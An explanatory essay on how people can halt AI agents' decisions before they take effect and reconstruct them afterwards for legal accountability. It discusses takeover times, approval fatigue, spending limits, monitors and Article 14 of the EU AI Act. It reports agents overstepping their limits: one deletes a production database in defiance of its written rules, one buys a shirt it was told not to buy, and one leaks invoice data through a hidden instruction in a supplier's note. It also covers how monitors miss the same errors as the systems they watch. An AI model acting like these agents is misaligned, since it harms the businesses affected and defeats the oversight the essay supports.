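# Stopping Opaque AI Decisions Before They Take Effect and Reconstructing Them Afterwards for Legal Accountability

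## What it means to stop a decision and to reconstruct one

Companies and public bodies use AI systems to place orders, trade shares, steer cars and score defendants. Some of these systems act faster than a person can follow, and some work in ways that even their makers cannot interpret. The people responsible for them therefore have two tasks. The first, ex ante intervention, is to prevent, change or halt a system's action before it causes harm. The second, ex post reconstruction, is to establish afterwards what the system did, in what circumstances and, as far as possible, why.

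An invented case illustrates both stopping a decision and reconstructing one. A furniture maker uses an AI agent, a language model with access to other software, to reorder timber. One night a warehouse update reports the stock of oak in pallets instead of boards, so 12,000 boards appear as 12. The agent orders 40,000 more. Two seconds pass between the update and the supplier's confirmation. The order costs more than the firm earns in a year, and the supplier's terms rule out cancellation. Intervention concerns what could have stopped the order in those two seconds, including anything the firm could have set up beforehand. Reconstruction starts the next morning, when the owner, the supplier, the company that sold the agent and eventually perhaps a judge want to know how the order came to be placed.

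Similar events have already happened. In April 2026 Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, said that an AI agent had wiped three months of customer data in nine seconds. Baba Aissa (2026), in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* (French for "It is entirely this guy's fault"), described the quarrel that followed. Crane blamed the coding tool Cursor and the model Claude Opus, among others, while people online blamed him.

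### Opacity and where it comes from

A system that nobody can read is commonly called a "black box". Pasquale (2015) pointed out in *The Black Box Society* that the phrase has two senses. It can mean a recording device, like the data recorders in planes, trains and cars, or a system whose inputs and outputs people observe without being able to tell how one becomes the other. Much of reconstruction consists of putting a recorder into a system that nobody can read, so using "black box" here would be confusing. The term "opaque system" avoids this ambiguity. It means any system whose inputs and outputs people can see, but where the people responsible for it cannot follow how the inputs lead to the outputs.

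*Through A Glass, Darkly* (Chesterman, 2020) defines opacity as "the quality of being difficult to understand or explain" and distinguishes three sources of it: secrecy, complexity and machine learning.

Secrecy is the easiest kind of opacity to remove, because a court can order disclosure. A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison and cited a high risk score from COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. Its developer treats the scoring method as a trade secret, so neither Loomis nor his lawyer could see or question how the score was calculated. Yet the COMPAS score for violent reoffending comes from an ordinary equation, which weighs a history of violence and noncompliance against age, age at first arrest and education, much as a car insurer estimates the risk of an accident. Chesterman recounts in *AI's "Black Box" Problem* that no court ordered disclosure, and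 that the Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld the sentence because other factors supported the score and it was "not determinative". Firms can also hide information by burying it in what they disclose. Pasquale mentions the tactic of answering an investigator's request with 30 million pages of documents.

A program that several teams have patched over many years may become so complex that no single employee understands all of it. Specialists with enough patience could still work through it, and courts have long called expert witnesses for such purposes.

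Machine learning creates a harder kind of opacity. In deep learning, a training process adjusts the numbers inside a large network until its outputs fit the examples or the goal, and no programmer writes the resulting rule. The programmers of AlphaGo, the Google system that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, could not explain how it arrived at its strategies. Neither a court order nor an expert can readily resolve this kind of opacity. Chesterman sees three ways forward: finding new forms of explanation, accepting that people cannot explain some machine decisions, or ruling that machines should not make certain decisions.

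A single system can be opaque for all of these reasons. The provider, the organisation that supplies the oak-buying agent, keeps the model confidential. The order passes through software from several companies. Even if a judge made the provider hand over the model, the experts would receive an enormous list of numbers, no single one of which shows why the order was for 40,000 boards.

Kroll (2018), in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, objects to this way of talking. Kroll argues that people can always understand a system through its design goals and through its inputs, outputs and outcomes. Whoever deploys a system has already judged it fit for a purpose, and to do so without reasons for that judgement is malpractice. On this view, opacity is a choice by those in control. Pasquale similarly defines it as "remediable incomprehensibility". The argument is convincing about who must answer for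 a system, but it helps less with explaining a single decision. Kroll grants that the mechanisms of learned systems are generally hard to understand, but replies that for many purposes nobody needs to understand them, just as nobody needs to know how a human colleague's brain works. Ten thousand test orders would show the furniture maker how often the agent overbuys, but not what caused it to overbuy on that particular night.

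*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) points out that investigators can inspect the mechanism of an AI system in ways they cannot inspect a human official's brain. Interpretability research, which tries to read a model's internal activity, may eventually make some learned systems easier to understand, but researchers still disagree about when such readings mean anything.

### Speed is a separate problem

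A decision can take effect too quickly for anyone to stop it even when the rule behind it is easy to read. Suppose the furniture maker had used no AI, only a line of code that orders 40,000 boards if fewer than 100 remain. The code runs in a few thousandths of a second, and the same error in the warehouse file produces the same bill. Pasquale's remark that software carries out thousands of rules "in a fraction of a second" applies to readable programs like this one. AlphaGo, by contrast, was opaque but slow enough to follow. A game of Go between professionals takes hours, and Lee had time to study each move, including one in the first game that he later said no human would have played, but the extra time did not show him why AlphaGo chose its moves.

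The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A hard limit is a preset bound that automatically blocks an action and that the operator cannot override on the spot. A limit of 5,000 boards would stop the AI agent and the line of code equally well, and whoever sets it need not know how either one works. Understanding the line of code perfectly gives the owner no more time to interrupt it. Opacity does matter when somebody has to choose the limits. The firm can see the worst the line of code can do by reading it, but it has to test the agent to find the worst the agent can do, and it may not think of the right test.

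### Where the person stands

Engineers and lawyers describe human control by a person's position relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in information and acts on it.

- **Human-in-the-loop:** the system recommends and a person takes the decision. The sentencing judge who reads a COMPAS score is in this position.
- **Human-on-the-loop** (Chesterman writes "over"): the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. An Uber employee sat at the wheel of a self-driving car on these terms in 2018, ready to brake.
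- **Human-out-of-the-loop:** the system runs with little or no human involvement, like the oak-buying agent at night.

The first two differ in what happens when the person does nothing. If the firm's buyer is asleep, an order for oak that needs the buyer's approval doesn't go through, but an order the buyer can only cancel does. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (2026) makes the same distinction between systems whose outputs people can override and systems that need a human judgement before certain actions execute.

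However, the labels can overstate how much control a person has. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter test, based on how many of the machine's questions to a person have answers that can change the result, other than by stopping it. In the paper's example of a route planner, a driver who can only accept or reject one proposed route is doing "trivial monitoring", one who chooses among several finished routes is taking an "endpoint action", and one who helps to settle the destination, timing and stops is engaged in "involved interaction". By this test, a buyer who clicks "approve" on order after order is only monitoring, however the firm's policy describes the role. A bare veto is still useful as a safety measure, as Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge, but it relies on a passive person and can fail because of fatigue, too much trust in the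 machine or reluctance to halt a process.

### Three levels of reconstruction

The lowest level of reconstruction is a record of what happened. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes this in its principle of auditability, which states that authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions during and after the run. It recommends that developers log inputs, calls to other software, outputs, outcomes and traces of the agent's reasoning, including rejected plans. For the oak order, the record would hold the warehouse file as the agent received it, the agent's version and settings, the order, the supplier's reply and any warning that reached a person.

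Accurate logs are not always enough to reconstruct a decision. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one. The retailer has an order from the user's account, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be correct, but nothing in them links the charge to the task. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) calls this a gap between integrity and answerability, because an untampered log cannot support a finding that depends on information it never recorded.

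In a replay, an investigator runs the same version of the system on the recorded inputs to see whether the outcome is the same. In a counterfactual test, the investigator changes one thing, here the unit in the warehouse file, and sees whether the outcome changes.

In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) ran tests of this sort on agents in a simulated back office of an online retailer. They collected 62 runs in which an agent had failed its task. For each run, another model picked one step and proposed a different action. The program then restored the exact state before that step, substituted the new action and let the original agent continue, and it did this five times. It repeated the procedure with the agent's original action as a placebo, since agents sometimes succeed on a second attempt anyway. When the highest-scoring of 13 models proposed the changes, the success rate was 51.3 percentage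 points higher than with the placebo. For five of the failures, no model proposed a change that worked. Canale and Soulis caution that a change that works may not be at the earliest cause of the failure. The oak case is similarly ambiguous, because either a corrected unit or an instruction never to buy more than 5,000 boards would have prevented the order.

The third level is the reasons for the decision, such as why a low stock figure led to an order for 40,000 boards rather than 4,000. The owner can ask the agent, which will probably give a fluent answer. That answer is a post-hoc explanation, an account of a decision produced afterwards by the system itself or by a separate method. Its value depends on its faithfulness, which is how closely it matches what actually produced the decision. Kroll warns of "just-so" stories that make a wrong account seem credible. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional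 AI* proposes that institutions record the reasoning as it occurs instead of summarising it later. This removes hindsight but does not guarantee that the recorded steps produced the result.

### What legal accountability requires

Legal accountability means that some person or organisation must answer in law for the harm. Under existing US law, an AI agent bears no legal responsibility, as PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) notes. In the oak case, those who might be accountable are the provider, the deployer (the organisation that uses the system), and possibly the supplier or an individual employee.

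A court or regulator wants to know who had a duty, what they could foresee, what caused the harm and what anyone can prove. In the furniture maker's case, the question of duty is whether the company owed it to itself or its creditors to cap the agent's orders, or whether the provider should have shipped the agent with a cap. Foreseeability depends partly on whether the warehouse file had ever switched units before, and causation on whether the order would still have gone out if the figure had been correct. Legal systems have their own doctrines of fault and causation for answering these questions. Kroll strongly objects to calling a system's effects unforeseeable, because doing so "pre-apologizes" for its failures.

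Much of this concerns what people did before the event, so contracts, test reports and emails may settle it without anyone looking inside the model. Proving causation usually takes more evidence, and a counterfactual test can supply some of it. The system's reasons are indispensable when the lawfulness of a decision depends on its grounds. Chesterman contrasts medicine, where regulators accept a drug based on trials even if nobody knows quite how it works, with legal decisions, which rest on an individual assessment of the case. A court might resolve the dispute over the oak without learning why the agent chose 40,000, but it could hardly review a prison sentence or a rejected job application without knowing the reasons.

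Agents make proof particularly difficult because their actions cross company boundaries. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) suggests checking whether somebody can follow one delegated action through authorization, execution, evidence, intervention and remedy, or whether the trail is lost across separate logs and support queues. The AI AGENT Act, a US bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, could solve part of this problem. It would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records of their actions. According to Fortune, it would not expressly require a chain of evidence that links the different companies' systems.

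### How the two tasks depend on each other

The less able a firm is to stop an agent's decisions, the more it depends on records of them. If it lets an agent buy at night with no spending cap and nobody watching, its logs will be its only evidence in a dispute over who pays. Reconstruction can lead to compensation and to a better system next time, but it cannot undo harms such as the deletion of data without a backup, a wire transfer to a fraudster or an injury to a pedestrian. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) therefore treats review after the fact as insufficient for irreversible actions. These need intervention in real time, through confirmation prompts before high-impact actions, undo functions where the technology allows them, and limits that the deployer can adjust. The control software should hold back only the action that needs approval and let the agent continue with whatever does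 not depend on it, so that the prompts do not halt all work.

Skill at explaining failures does not ensure skill at preventing them. Canale and Soulis also had five models supervise runs as they unfolded. Before each irreversible step, such as a refund or a cancellation, the supervising model could let the action proceed or replace it. It could replace only one action per run, and it did not know whether the run would end badly. GPT-6.1 Sol, among the best at diagnosing finished failures, was the weakest live supervisor and scored 14.5 points lower at preventing failures than at explaining them on the same runs.

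Some mechanisms can both stop a decision and help reconstruct it. In the shirt example, the agent's provider could turn the request into a signed list of limits (search for 15 minutes, no purchase) that travels with the agent to the retailer. The retailer's system could then refuse the order. If it accepted the order, the list would be evidence that the agent had gone beyond its task.

The human overseer is involved in both tasks, which raises a problem of blame. *AI Agents Under EU Law* discusses the warning that this person may become a "liability sponge", blamed for failures that nobody in that position could have prevented. Giving the overseer more to do only partly solves this. Chiodo and colleagues argue that frequent exchanges between person and machine make the process easier to explain, since each exchange leaves a trace, but make it harder to tell whose input led to the harm. The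 decision record therefore has to cover the overseer as well as the machine, including when the first warning appeared, what was on the screen, and how much of the time budget (the interval between the first usable sign of trouble and the harm) was left.

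## Whether a human can stop the system in time, and by what means

A person can stop a system only if stopping it takes less time than the harm takes to arrive. Stopping has five parts, and together they have to fit within the time budget:

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act + time for the system to halt < time to harm

The time a person has to intervene starts at the first usable sign of trouble, which may come well after the trouble begins. In the oak example, the warehouse file was already wrong when it arrived, but a person watching the agent would have noticed nothing until a draft order for 40,000 boards appeared. Halting the agent also takes time, which is easy to forget. By the time it receives a stop command, it may already have sent requests to other companies' computers, which will carry them out regardless.

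Drivers need about 2.7 seconds on average to take over from an automated system. At 30 metres per second, or 108 kilometres an hour, a car covers 81 metres in that time, before the driver begins to brake. Firm braking, at 7 metres per second squared, takes another 64 metres, so the warning has to come about 145 metres before the obstacle for the car to stop in time. If the warning comes at 100 metres, a driver who takes the average time and brakes without steering away still hits the obstacle at about 25 metres per second.

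Suppose an AI system produces 1,200 decisions an hour and one employee has to approve each of them. The employee has three seconds per decision. If a proper review takes two minutes, each hour's decisions require 2,400 minutes of work, so keeping up would take 40 reviewers working without breaks.

A driver can run out of time to intervene because the car keeps moving while the driver thinks. A decision that needs approval can wait, but the queue grows, and the reviewer can clear it only by reading less. Research on drivers mostly measures how much time they have to react, while research on AI agents mostly looks at the limits of reviewers' attention.

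### How long drivers take

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 520 mean or median takeover times from 129 studies. They measured each time from the warning, or from the critical event on the road, to the moment the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. In that interval the driver has to perceive the signal, understand it, choose a response and move hands and feet back to the controls. Drivers were faster when the situation was urgent, when the warning used sound or vibration, and when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment. They were slower when they were holding a device or looking at something other than the road. Age had no consistent effect.

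The average of those 520 values is 2.72 seconds, according to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles by Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026). The individual means range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest comes from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, which suggests that people use the time they get. An earlier review that Zhang and colleagues cite found the same pattern with shorter time budgets: drivers given 3, 4, 6 and 7 seconds took an average of 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 seconds, respectively. The 2.72-second average therefore depends partly on how much time drivers had and is not fixed by human physiology.

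Liang and colleagues report that drivers who have little time to take over tend to overreact and control the car worse. More time improves the outcome up to a point, but drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm. Zhang and colleagues summarise one review that judged less than seven seconds insufficient for a fully distracted driver and another that considered ten seconds adequate. The ten-second figure also appears in rules for automated driving.

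The slowest responses matter most for safety. Some drivers take much longer than average to take over, so setting the time budget at the mean leaves a considerable share of drivers without enough time. Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict how long each driver will need in the current situation and add a buffer. This requires a good prediction, but their review identifies 23 factors that influence takeover time, many of which also influence one another.

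After drivers touch the controls, they still need time to bring the car under control. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* measured the two stages separately in 540 takeovers. Drivers took an average of 3.12 seconds to press the takeover button and another 3.89 seconds to regain control, though the second stage took as long as 21.2 seconds. The two averages add up to about seven seconds, in which the car would travel 210 metres at the speed in the example above.

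Some systems warn the driver too late to take over. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles* tested two real cars in situations that exceeded what their automation could handle. On average, one car warned the driver 0.56 seconds before it left its lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. Even an alert, well-trained driver who relies on such a warning cannot pass the time-budget test.

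Most of these numbers come from simulators, and Liang and colleagues caution that times in real cars can differ substantially. They calculate an average of only 1.14 seconds across 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers. The exact time for a given road is therefore uncertain, but even the fastest of these averages is hundreds of times too slow to stop a system that acts in milliseconds.

### How well people watch and approve

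In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that the more a system does by itself, the less its operators practise the task and follow what is going on, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. She called this an irony of automation. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply this to AI agents and connect it with several well-documented weaknesses. Vigilance, the ability to stay alert for a rare signal, declines when nothing happens for a long time. Automation bias leads people to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Skills fade without use. Experienced programmers who supervise coding agents also take shortcuts, such as treating the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do. This is a position paper, and some of its evidence on agents comes from early studies and users' own reports, but experiments from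 2026 are consistent with its argument.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Claude Code is a coding agent that, in manual mode, asks for permission before running a command. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with vigilance wearing off. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. It stopped 800 that testers had approved, while testers stopped 6 that it let through. Another 110 commands got past both.

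Anthropic was testing its own product and used the results to justify making the automated check the default. The testers also worked in a practice environment, where they had no code of their own to lose. These are reasons to doubt the exact size of the gap, but they give little reason to doubt its direction. In ordinary use, users approve 97% of permission requests, which is consistent with the gap. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, so they evidently do push back when asked about something they can judge.

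What the approval prompt shows also affects whether a person stops a harmful action. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to each approve or deny 12 agent actions, half of which were malicious. In one scenario, the user had told an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note led the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asked to send to the auditor. The tool was permitted, the recipient was approved and the file name looked ordinary. Only the file's history showed that sending it would break the user's rule.

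Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt:

| Prompt | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's original rule and a full log in order of time | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

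Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Rearranging the same facts may have helped further, but the range of plausible values includes no effect. Even with the best prompt, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe actions, and they took twice as long as with the worst. At 33 seconds each, 1,200 decisions an hour would require about eleven reviewers, compared with five or six using the short description. The study probably overstates how well reviewers would do in practice, because half of the requests were malicious. Someone who sees one dangerous request among hundreds has much less reason to look closely, which may be why Anthropic's testers did so much worse.

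Many users stop reviewing agents' requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports about agents and users' files, found that the user's review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of those, users had approved everything automatically, and in 31 the prompt had told them too little (some reports involved both). The study gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. Interviews and other evidence in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggest that repeated approval can come from fatigue or pressure to deliver, so a firm should not read it as growing trust in the agent.

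Ben Green went further in a 2022 critique of government policies on human oversight, arguing that people cannot do what such policies expect of them and that a nominal overseer therefore makes a flawed system look acceptable. Green proposed that an institution should have to justify using the system at all and produce evidence that its form of oversight works, and that the public should then have a say through democratic review. This rightly puts the burden of proof on the institution. Reviewers can still be useful, since the volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study stopped three quarters of the unsafe actions when they had the right facts and half a minute to read them.

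### What a person needs in order to intervene

Human intervention is only nominal unless the person has enough information, enough time, an effective means of stopping the system and the authority to use it. Suppose the furniture maker puts an employee on the night shift to watch the oak-buying agent. The employee needs to see the draft order and the warehouse figure behind it, and to know that a workshop that uses a few thousand boards a month cannot need 40,000. The employee also needs enough time to act before the order goes out, and a cancel button that works. The employee must be allowed to cancel without waking the owner, and must not expect a reprimand if the order turns out to be genuine.

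Chiodo and colleagues take a similar list from Sterz and colleagues, who require that overseers understand the system, have the self-control to act on their own judgement, have the power to intervene effectively and share the aims of the oversight. A firm can easily neglect the overseer's motives. For example, an employee whose bonus depends on keeping the workshop supplied may let a doubtful order pass. Chiodo and colleagues also catalogue failures, including late notification and too little time to react.

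The means of stopping a system can fail without anyone noticing. After one interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several of an agent's requests, the agent continued with another approach, and the interviewee could not tell whether it still respected the boundary. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn of an "illusion of human control" when an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the ability to do so. They also point out that oversight can work at a slower pace. A radiologist who corrects an AI-written report works in real time, while a developer who watches for declining accuracy over weeks and retrains the system protects future patients. This slower oversight allows more time to act, but it comes too late for the person whose case revealed the fault.

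### The means of stopping

The means of stopping the system differ mainly in whether a person has to act during the emergency. The table lists them in the order they apply, from before the action to after it.

| Means | What it needs | Time budget it suits | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | A reviewer with the relevant facts and a manageable number of requests | Any, if the action can wait | Habitual approval, or a queue that nobody can clear |
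| Delay | An action that loses little by waiting, and somebody who looks in the meantime | Minutes to days | Nobody looks, or another route avoids the delay |
| Soft limit | A threshold and an operator who reads the warning | Seconds to minutes | The operator overrides it by reflex |
| Hard limit | A measurable bound on every route to the action | Milliseconds | Harm occurs within the bound, or the bound blocks something urgent |
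| Automatic halt | A reliable signal of trouble and a monitor that the system cannot alter | Milliseconds to seconds | Missed signals and false alarms |
| Kill switch | Somebody who notices, and a switch that reaches every running part | Usually tens of seconds or more | Somebody presses it too late, or requests already sent continue |
| Fallback state | A condition that is safe at each stage of the task | As long as the transition takes | No safe condition exists, or nobody can take over |
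| Rollback | A separate copy of the earlier state | After the action, until others rely on its result | The effects have left the system, or the copy is gone too |

Approval works best when it is rarely required. A firm could let the agent reorder up to 500 boards without asking, so that the employee can concentrate on the few larger orders. The approval prompt should also make the stakes clear. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that it show whether the action can be undone, because two commands of the same type may carry very different risks. A delay helps more, because it gives the buyer time to stop an order. If every order above 5,000 boards waits until nine in the morning, the buyer has hours instead of two seconds, and the workshop loses nothing as long as it has a few days' stock.

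A soft limit may be set at the same 5,000 boards as a hard limit, but it only displays a warning, which the operator can click through. Trading rules rely heavily on hard limits because no trader can review orders at machine speed. But a hard limit also blocks a legitimate order for 6,000 boards, so somebody with authority has to be able to change it through a slower procedure.

Some limits bind an AI agent more firmly than its user. Anthropic designed Claude Code's automated check never to approve "hard denies", a category that includes sending code or passwords to outsiders, but the user can leave the automated mode or run the command personally. Users also weaken limits in advance. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets certain commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules are so broad that they effectively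 permit anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. The automated mode now ignores users' broadest rules while it is running.

Only an automatic halt can both assess a situation and act within a second. A simple example is Claude Code, which returns to asking for approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. Hossain and colleagues built a more elaborate monitor for cases like the one in which the invoice data went to the auditor. It records the agent's actions without relying on the agent's own account of them, and tracks which files derive from which. A new file built from several sources inherits the restrictions on all of them. Before each consequential action, the monitor classifies it as allowed, a violation or unknown, and in its cautious setting it blocks the last two. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations. For one agent,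 it cut the share of runs with an unsafe effect from 43.3% to 5.0%, though it also prevented the agent from completing a small number of legitimate tasks.

Data from real use give some support to automated checks. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

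When one AI system monitors another, the two may fail on the same cases. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, expresses this with a model from older research on software reliability. Let *b(x)* be the probability that the first system makes an error in situation *x*, and *t(x)* the probability that the monitor misses it. The probability that the first system makes an error and the monitor misses it is then

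P(escape) = E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)

where E stands for the average over all situations and Cov, the covariance, measures how far the difficult situations coincide. Suppose an agent errs in 10% of situations and its monitor misses 10% of errors. If the difficult situations are unrelated, 1% of situations end in an undetected error. If the monitor is blind in exactly the situations where the agent errs, the figure is 10%, and the monitor has achieved nothing. Ghanem argues that systems from the same model family, or with the same training data, tend towards the second result. Related experiments support this, although nobody has yet measured it across all the roles Ghanem considers. A fixed spending cap has no such weakness, and so it remains useful beside a cleverer monitor.

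A kill switch depends on a person noticing the problem, so it fails the time-budget test for any single fast action. It is useful against harm that accumulates, as at Knight Capital, a trading firm whose software sent faulty orders for about 45 minutes in 2012. The switch must stop every running copy of the system and should also cancel the system's passwords and access keys, or a copy on another server will keep running. Ghanem counts the authority to halt everything among the functions that people must keep, because a fault or an attacker may have disabled all the automatic checks at once. Operators can find out how long the switch takes to work only by running drills.

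### When halting is itself dangerous

Stopping a system can itself cause harm. A car that stops in a motorway lane becomes an obstacle. An agent halted while moving customer records between two databases may leave some records in both and others in neither, and a trading program halted between a purchase and the matching sale leaves its owner with shares it did not intend to keep. People may also depend on a system's warnings. Gaube and colleagues use the example of a program that flags possible bleeding in brain scans. If the hospital switches it off because of false alarms, an urgent scan may wait behind routine ones.

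Designers therefore need to choose a fallback state for each stage of a task. A car can slow down while it waits for its driver to take over. The agent with the customer records could finish the current record, make no further changes and keep the old database available. The hospital needs radiologists who can still work through the queue without the program. Bainbridge's irony applies here too, because staff who have relied on the program for years may have become slower at working without it.

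A command to stop a process can itself cause damage. In one of Anthropic's internal sessions, an agent tried to end processes across roughly two thousand groups of running programs and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors. An automated check flagged the commands before they ran. Limits on an agent's actions should therefore cover its ability to shut down other programs.

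A system should halt more readily when stopping would do less harm. An email or a timber order can usually wait, so it makes sense to block it on weak suspicion or, as Hossain and colleagues' monitor does, when evidence is missing. A car on a motorway needs stronger evidence before it brakes hard, because braking on a false alarm may cause a collision.

### A database deleted in nine seconds

Several of these means failed together at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* reports that on 24 April 2026, a coding agent doing a routine task in a test environment ran into a problem with login credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. To do so, it searched for an access token, which works like a password, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created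 the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed deletions. The agent sent a single command, and Railway's system deleted the live database without asking for confirmation.

Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. Volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study typically took 16 seconds to decide on the simplest prompt. To stop the deletion, a person watching the screen would have had to step in earlier, when the agent began to search for a token, and to realise that the volume held live data. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. Rental firms had customers arriving on Saturday morning and no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the records from payments, calendars and emails.

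Crane wrote before anyone knew whether the data could be saved. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, reports that the company later recovered the database. Crane says that Railway offered no way to restrict what a token could do. According to Abdelwahab, narrower tokens existed, but the website didn't make it obvious which to choose. Crane also believed that the backups had disappeared with the volume, whereas Abdelwahab says that the deletion only made them look unavailable and that Railway keeps separate copies for disaster recovery.

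They agree that the central failure was a gap in Railway's deletion delay. A customer who deleted a volume through the website had 48 hours to undo it, but the same deletion through the programming interface, which the agent used, took effect at once. Railway has since extended the 48 hours to the interface and now also delays the deletion of backups.

PocketOS had also given the agent written rules against destructive commands. The agent broke them, and Crane concludes that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing". A token that could only manage web addresses would have been a hard limit, whatever the agent tried to do. Crane also calls for a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner. Typing "DELETE" into a box would be little protection, because an agent can type it too.

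### Moving the decision upstream

If people are too slow to judge each action, they can decide beforehand what the system may do. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, find a precedent in aviation, where autopilots and electronic flight controls turned pilots from direct operators into people who adjust settings and define boundaries. Setting limits in advance leaves plenty of time to choose them. The furniture maker can spend an afternoon choosing a cap on timber orders, asking the accountant what the firm can afford and testing whether the cap works. The cap can then block an order within milliseconds, at any hour.

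Ghanem offers five criteria for deciding how much freedom a system should have to take an action: the action's consequences, whether it is reversible, how urgent it is, how easily somebody can verify it and whether an attacker might interfere. The oak order was expensive, irreversible, not urgent and easy to check by looking in the warehouse, so there was a strong case for delaying it. In other cases, the criteria favour autonomy. In a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, automated systems had to find and repair planted software flaws without human help. They found 54 of the 63 flaws and produced accepted repairs for 68% of those they found. Tests could verify much of that work, so involving a person at every step would have added delay and little safety.

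Critics object that a limit catches only harms that somebody foresaw and could measure. Liu and Xu describe a "rule blind zone", which a system enters when conditions change in ways its rules were not designed for. A cap of 5,000 boards per order does not stop eight orders of 5,000, or an order of 4,900 boards of the wrong thickness. An unfair rejection of a job applicant has no natural unit to which a limit could apply. The invoice example is harder still, since each step was permitted and only the combination was forbidden.

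The objection is correct but weaker than it appears, because setting a limit on outcomes requires foreseeing only the harm, not its cause. The furniture maker needed to know only that it could not survive a timber bill larger than its annual income, not that a warehouse file would switch from boards to pallets. A monthly spending cap protects against such a bill whether the cause is a wrong unit, a hacked account or a misunderstanding by the agent, and it also covers the eight smaller orders. Monitors that track where data came from can extend limits to some forbidden combinations.

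The remaining harms are those nobody has thought of and those no one can express as a rule. The usual safeguard is a human reviewer, but reviewers also have trouble with these harms. In Hossain and colleagues' study, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either of the two most informative prompts when the violation depended on a connection across several steps. If actions of this kind are also irreversible, a firm may have to knowingly accept the risk or not give the task to the system.

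### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

European law requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, a category that includes many uses in employment, education and access to essential services. *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires providers to design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider may build them in, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or both.

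The article then lists what the overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. They must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, spot anomalies, interpret its output and remain aware of automation bias. They must be free to disregard, override or reverse the output or not to use the system at all, and able to halt it "in a safe state" with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. For certain systems that identify people from biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. The law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

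These duties correspond closely to the conditions of information, authority and effective means, but they omit time. Article 14 sets no minimum time for a person to act and no maximum caseload, so providers, deployers and eventually the courts have to derive these limits from the word "effectively". A stop button that nobody could press in time would hardly satisfy that word. The requirement on automation bias is also modest, since a reviewer can be fully aware of the tendency and still have only three seconds per case. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the Act for focusing on providers and neglecting two causes of the bias, the design of systems and the circumstances of their use.

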